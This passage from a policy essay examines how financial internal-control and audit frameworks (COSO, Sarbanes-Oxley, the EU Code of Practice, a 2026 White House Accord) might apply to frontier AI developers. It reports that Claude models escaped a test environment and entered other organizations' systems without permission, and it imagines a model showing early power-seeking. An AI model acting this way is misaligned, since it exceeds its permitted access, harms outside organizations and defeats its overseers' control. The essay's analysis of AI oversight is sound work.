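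Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They think annual audits suit governance and stable systems, while models and fast-changing controls may need quarterly or twice-yearly audits after an incident or a jump in capabilities. For unexpected events, they suggest a quick, limited review of six to eight weeks. Software could also check some controls continuously, but this would be expensive.

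### The EU's division of responsibility

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a structure very close to the three lines. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers "systemic risk," meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement is due to start in August 2026.

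The Code's eighth commitment divides responsibility into four parts. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research or products own the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

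The Code's suggested arrangement requires a developer to choose a monitoring executive who does not also run research or product development. This is stricter than the IIA's model, which lets a company blend the first and second lines. The Code is less strict about the third line, internal audit. The AI Act itself has no rule on internal audit, and as Gomez and colleagues observe, the Code lets developers decide how to staff and structure the assurance work. A developer could therefore sign the Code without creating the kind of team Schuett has in mind.

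### COSO's controls for generative AI

Once a company has assigned people their responsibilities, it needs to give them controls to operate. In February 2026 COSO published detailed advice on controls for generative AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*. It addresses companies that use the technology and does not cover training frontier models. In its examples, a new version of a model usually comes from a vendor, and the company needs to check it.

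COSO sorts the uses of generative AI into eight types: extracting data, transforming it, processing transactions, running multi-step workflows, forecasting, monitoring for anomalies, summarizing, and working with people through chat. It then applies the 17 principles from its 2013 framework. Under the principle on technology, for example, a company would restrict access to a model's configuration and require documented approval for changes, much as it would for any other IT asset.

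The advice ends with a roadmap of six steps, which a company repeats. The company sets up a governance structure, lists every use of generative AI, assesses the risks, designs controls, puts them into operation, and monitors them.

A retailer might use a model to match invoices to orders and post the results to its accounts. It would put the system on its list with a named owner, then identify a control for each risk and evidence that the control operates. The table adapts COSO's advice to this case.

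| What could go wrong | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches an invoice to the wrong order | The system posts only matches above a tested confidence level and sends the rest to a person | Log of posted and queued items, with confidence scores |
| Someone lowers the confidence level to clear a backlog | Several people must approve the change, and staff check a sample afterward | Signed approvals and sample results |
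| One person both sets the level and reviews the matches | The company separates the two jobs | Record of who may do what |
| The vendor updates the model and accuracy falls | Staff retest the system before using the new version | Version record and test results |

The more the retailer relies on the model, the more evidence it needs. If a manager approves postings by looking only at the model's output, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting, including a record of the prompt, the settings and the model version. If someone repeats the matching on a sample and documents the result, less evidence is enough.

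These controls work because each match has a right answer, which anyone can check against the invoice and the order. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon has no such simple way to check the model's answers. The control in the row about lowering the confidence level is easier to apply to AI. A developer could also require several people to approve any change to its safety thresholds, keep a record of the change, and retest the model afterward.

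### What the fraud studies found

Requiring several signatures gives little protection if the chief executive can get them all by asking. COSO has funded two large studies that suggest how much this kind of management override matters.

For *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1999), Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson read more than 800 SEC enforcement releases from 1987 to 1997. They found nearly 300 companies that the SEC had accused of fraudulent reporting and examined a random sample of about 200. The SEC named the chief executive in 72 percent of cases, the chief financial officer in 43 percent, and at least one of the two in 83 percent.

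Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, repeated the study for 1998 to 2007. This time they examined all 347 companies they found and compared them with similar companies that the SEC had not accused. The SEC again named the chief executive in 72 percent of cases, but the share in which it named the finance chief had risen to 65 percent, and the share in which it named at least one of the two had risen to 89 percent.

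The 89 percent figure doesn't measure how often controls fail, because when a control stops a dishonest executive, there is no fraud for the SEC to find. The SEC also chooses which cases to pursue, and most of the companies and people it names neither admit nor deny the allegations. Within two years of the SEC's last release on a case, prosecutors had indicted 21 percent of the chief executives, and courts had convicted about two-thirds of those. Even with a generous allowance for these limits, top executives feature in most of the known frauds, as the Treadway Commission found in the 1980s.

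The comparison between fraud and non-fraud companies gives less support to the idea that changing a company's formal structure prevents fraud. In the 1999 study, a quarter of the fraud companies had no audit committee, and most of the existing committees met about once a year. By the 2010 study, almost all the companies in both groups had one, typically with three members and nearly four meetings a year. Fraud companies had more insiders on their boards in the 1990s, but that difference disappeared after stock exchanges tightened their rules in 2000.

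This means that an AI developer's independent committee is weak evidence that its executives follow the rules. Independent directors may still prevent fraud, but a comparison can't measure how much when every company has to have them.

The fraud companies did still differ from the others in how often they changed their outside auditor. Twenty-six percent did so between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12 percent of the others over the same period. Some of those changes may have been innocent, but a board should probably take an interest when executives replace the people who check on them, including those who test an AI model before release.

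### Override in a decision to release a model

Suppose a developer's policy requires six weeks of safety testing before any new model is released. A rival announces a launch, and the chief executive wants to release in three weeks. He cuts the testing to two weeks. The testers find something worrying, so he asks a more optimistic team to interpret the results. Then he calls the model an update to an existing one, because the policy exempts updates. He can also have the policy rewritten if anyone objects.

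This resembles the Treadway Commission's sketch of a company that starts with longer hours in the shipping department and ends by booking false sales. The big difference is that the chief executive may never have to lie or break the law, because the developer wrote the policy and can usually change it. Sometimes it should, since a threshold can turn out to be badly drawn. Override is also harder to discover afterward, because a reckless release that happens to cause no harm looks just like a careful one, whereas false sales eventually leave a cash shortfall.

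The developer has to decide in advance what counts as an exception. It could treat any shortened test, altered threshold or reclassified model as one, and require staff to report it to the board before the release. Otherwise, someone could change the policy on the day of a release, and an auditor may still find that everyone followed it.

An independent reporting line would help the board learn what had happened, but perhaps not in time. Even the quick review that Gomez and colleagues describe takes longer than the three weeks in this example. An auditor who already attended the release meetings, as Schuett suggests auditors could, might warn the board the same day. Otherwise the reporting line would mainly act as a deterrent, since a chief executive who expects the board to find out may behave better.

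The board then has to be able to act. Formally, it has the most power, because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them and even lied. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left after protests from staff and a public outcry. Schuett says that nobody can tell what internal audit would have changed. It might at least have given the directors an independent record to show the employees and investors who wanted to know why they had dismissed him.

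Whistleblowing is the best answer to collusion. A chief executive may win over the head of risk and the head of audit, but it is harder to silence everyone who saw the test results. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could tell the board without making dangerous technical details public.

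That route doesn't help if the directors already know and agree with the chief executive. The engineer then needs to tell someone outside the company. The European Commission's Code partly covers this, because it lists not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities as one sign that a developer has a healthy risk culture.

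## Testing controls and having outsiders vouch for them

A company has to find out whether its controls are followed in practice, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe what it reports. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses both problems for financial reporting by requiring management to test the controls and, at companies that Section 404(b) still covers, requiring an outside auditor to test them too. The auditor has to follow the PCAOB's standard for these audits, *AS 2201*. Management has more latitude. Under the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), it can follow the SEC's guidance or carry out the assessment another way.

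### How auditors test a control

Auditors work from the top down, starting with the published accounts. They ask what could go badly wrong in each part and pick out the controls that would stop it. They can skip any control whose failure could not lead to a material misstatement. They often follow a single transaction through the company from beginning to end, questioning staff at each step and looking at the documents the staff use.

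They first test the design by asking whether the control would prevent or catch a material error if competent people with the right authority operated it exactly as written. The earlier rule that a second person must approve payments above $10,000 fails this test if a clerk can split a $15,000 invoice in two.

Then they test whether the control operates that way in practice. They can use four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. For the payment rule, performing the control again means comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery note to see whether the approver should have signed.

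Auditors need more evidence for riskier controls, and they change their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. A control can fail occasionally and still be judged effective, because the standard is only reasonable assurance.

If a control fails, the auditors judge how likely it is to let a misstatement through and how large the misstatement could be. Several small flaws affecting the same account can add up to a material weakness. A second control can make up for a faulty one only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

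At the end of the assessment, management acknowledges in writing that it is responsible for the controls, names the framework it used, and states whether the controls were effective at year-end. The auditor uses the same framework to give a separate opinion on whether they were effective. If there is even one material weakness, both must conclude that the controls were not effective. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

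The auditor's opinion on controls covers one date. A company that discovers a bad control in June can replace it, and if the new control has run long enough to test by December, the auditor can give a clean opinion then without testing the old one. That is tolerable for annual accounts, which the company also prepares at year-end. A similar opinion would give less assurance about an AI model in use since March, because it would not cover the controls in place earlier in the year.

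### A safety approval that runs 10,000 times a year

In another invented example, a developer's filter blocks questions about dangerous biology. Legitimate researchers can apply for an exemption, and someone on the safety team must approve each one before it takes effect. The developer grants 10,000 exemptions in a year. An auditor picks 25 at random and finds a signed approval for every one.

If a fraction *p* of all exemptions skipped the approval, the chance of a clean sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For a sample of 25, that rate is about 11 percent. The auditor therefore can't rule out that more than a thousand exemptions went through with no approval, although the true rate may well be zero.

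| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Missed approvals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

(The formula assumes a very large number of exemptions. With exactly 10,000, about 2,600 clean tests would be enough for the last row.)

A sample of 25 can be reasonable for payments because a missed approval usually puts one invoice at risk, many errors have to add up before they become material, and the auditor also checks the accounts directly. With the exemptions, one missed approval for the wrong applicant could be serious on its own, and that applicant may be looking for a gap in the control. If the approval step fails at random once in 1,000 times, someone who applies 1,000 times under different names has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

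Software could check all 10,000 exemptions against the approval log, so the auditor would not need to sample. But this would show only whether someone signed each exemption. To find out whether the approver was right, an expert would have to assess the applicant again, which is expensive enough that the auditor would probably go back to sampling.

Both checks depend on records that staff made at the time. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill on advanced AI, on this point. He thinks oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

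None of this measures the chance of a catastrophe either. Suppose the worry is that one exemption in a million ends in disaster. To rule out a higher rate from experience alone, the developer would need about three million harmless exemptions, or 300 years' worth. An auditor can give decent assurance that a safety procedure took place, but whether the procedure keeps the risk low enough depends mostly on its design, and evidence about the design has to come from experiments and expert judgment.

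### What would count as a material weakness in AI?

The simplest way to define a material weakness in AI safeguards is to replace "material misstatement" in the accounting definition with "serious harm." A developer would then have a material weakness if there were a reasonable possibility that its safeguards would fail to prevent or detect serious harm in time.

"Reasonable possibility" is too lenient a threshold for the worst harms. An accountant might not apply the phrase to a 1 percent chance, but a 1 percent chance of starting an epidemic is far too high. "Serious" is also vague, and AI governance has no counterpart to the reasonable investor, whose concerns determine what is material in a set of accounts.

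A better definition might call a flaw material if it left the developer unable to show that its total risk was within its risk limit. In the earlier example of three products sharing one filter, a way around the filter raised the total risk to 30 in 10,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. That flaw would be a material weakness even if nobody had exploited it. This definition only works for a developer that has set a limit.

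The PCAOB also lists four signs that a company may have a material weakness, and these are easier to adapt. The right-hand column gives possible equivalents at an AI developer.

| Sign in accounting | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| Senior managers committed fraud, however small | Senior managers hid a test result or bypassed a required test |
| The company restated its accounts to correct a material error | The company corrected a safety report in a way that changed its conclusion |
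| The auditor found a material error that the company's controls would have missed | Outside testers found a dangerous capability that the company's own tests would have missed |
| The audit committee oversees reporting badly | The board committee oversees safety badly |

### Whether companies give warning

Most companies with weak controls don't disclose them before their accounts turn out to be wrong, as Section 404 intended. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, so every company had a weakness to report. According to their own summary of the work, 32.4 percent had reported one at the time, and that share was falling. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective.

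Large companies were less likely to report an existing weakness, as were companies that needed to raise money and those that paid their auditors more for non-audit work. Companies were more likely to report one when the auditor put in more effort or when the auditor or managers had recently changed. This suggests that incentives affect reporting, as does the difficulty of finding flaws. Rice and Weber caution that the results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

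Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied what happened to companies that disclosed weak controls before restating their accounts. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged weak controls only when they restated. The companies that disclosed early were generally punished more. After controlling for the size and length of the misstatement, the researchers found that class-action lawsuits were 5 to 10 percent more likely and turnover among top managers was 15 to 26 percent more likely. They think an earlier warning makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know.

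This is probably the most important finding for anyone designing audits of AI. A developer that reports a weak safeguard gives evidence to anyone who might sue it after an accident. A reporting rule will tend to produce reassuring reports unless developers face worse consequences for concealing a weakness than for admitting one.

Evidence on whether the auditor's attestation prevents restatements is thinner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among companies exempt from attestation, 73 percent cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. The gap is consistent with attestation helping, but in a sample this small it could easily be chance, and exempt companies differ in other ways. The figures also leave out restatements that were avoided because an auditor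 made a company fix something.

In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) objected to giving audits of controls the same status as audits of the accounts, since a company can have strong controls and still report wrong numbers, or report accurate numbers despite weak controls. He is right that controls are only a means, but they may be nearly all an auditor can check when the risk is a rare catastrophe, whereas an auditor of financial statements can also check the numbers directly.

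### What it costs

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that larger companies pay more to comply, but the cost is greater for smaller companies relative to their size. In a nonrepresentative sample of 96 companies, costs were 19 percent higher at those subject to attestation than at exempt ones.

Individual companies report bigger effects. According to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*, the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops skin disease treatments, told Congress that the company had spent $11 million complying with Section 404(b) and that the requirement had roughly doubled its auditor's fees. He was arguing for relief, so his company may not be typical. Allen (2025) testified that attestation may also reduce innovation at young companies of any size.

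A frontier developer could easily afford $11 million. It would worry more about delay, especially if its rivals did not face the same audit. This is a fairly good argument for applying the requirement to all frontier developers at once.

### Proposals to audit AI developers

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on how to hold AI companies accountable. Its *Financial Assurance* (2024) collects the ideas that came from financial auditing. One was for public companies working on AI to assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. Another was an oversight board like the PCAOB to train auditors, check their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Commenters also wanted auditors to disclose their methods and terms of engagement, because "AI audit"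 can mean many things.

The NTIA considered the financial model worth exploring but only summarized these suggestions. The suggestions borrow openly from Sarbanes-Oxley, though the NTIA doesn't trace them to COSO. PwC, an accounting firm that sells audits, gave one of the warmest endorsements, calling financial reporting the "gold standard." A rule for public companies would also miss any developer that stayed private.

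*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It recommends that outside experts with access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction. It would also cover models that the company uses internally and has never released. The paper recommends auditing the whole organization because a test of one model could miss a problem in how the company makes decisions.

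Audits differ in how much confidence they can justify, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first, which they describe as the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

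Reporting an audit's level is more candid than reporting a simple pass. Sarbanes-Oxley auditors all aim for reasonable assurance, and readers may take their opinions as stronger evidence than they are. A developer that advertised a level-one audit would at least be telling readers that the auditors had taken a lot on trust.

Brundage and colleagues also depart from Sarbanes-Oxley, where an auditor's opinion applies to a single date. Under their proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest.

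Like some of the NTIA's commenters, the paper calls for a "PCAOB-style" body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market they describe, though some of the proposed rules would restrict their own employers.

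### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

- The company has internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
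- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The concern about models breaking into other systems was about something that had already happened. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents too.

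The structure closely resembles both the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added and the arrangement Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial reporting. That resemblance alone doesn't show that the accord is based on COSO's work, since many regulated industries divide these jobs in similar ways.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the six companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

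A company can hire its auditor a month before it has to write the standards the auditor will use, which is an odd order. By contrast, COSO's framework had existed for a decade before Congress required anyone to assess controls against it in Sarbanes-Oxley, and the first Section 404 reports came more than two years after the Act.

### What is missing

Outsiders were assessing AI models before the accord, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that most of them relied on public information and products. Developers that shared confidential material usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Developers could also strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor would not give an opinion on a company that restricted its work in that way.

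| | Sarbanes-Oxley | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to be audited | Federal law, with many exemptions | Voluntary commitment |
| Criteria | A recognized framework, usually COSO's | Each company's own minimum standards, due January 31 |
| What the auditor signs | An opinion on whether controls were effective at year-end | No standard form |
| Timing | Every year | No date for finishing the first audit |
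| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB, under the SEC | Nobody |
| Penalties | SEC action and investor lawsuits | None in the accord |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits, and one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar plea and thinks rules would also protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors would probably benefit from stricter rules, since Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, but the gap they point to is real. Congress created the PCAOB because it no longer trusted auditors to regulate themselves.

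Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has a more basic objection. He doubts that anything short of legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

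There is still a decent case for starting voluntarily. People don't yet agree on what good controls on a frontier model look like, and a law passed today might require companies to document the wrong ones for years. Early audits would show which tests are informative and give people practice in running them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as "a start," and its text allows for turning the measures into law later. COSO's framework followed roughly this path, since it was optional for most companies until Sarbanes-Oxley gave them a reason to use it.

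But Enron and WorldCom both collapsed at the end of the decade when this was optional. Only about a third of the restating companies in Rice and Weber's study reported their weaknesses when the law required it, so a developer under no legal duty seems unlikely to do better, particularly when a bad report could delay a release. A voluntary scheme would be more convincing if companies committed in advance to publishing the auditor's conclusion, whatever it was, on a set date.

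Illinois has passed S.B. 315, which ML Strategies describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI models.
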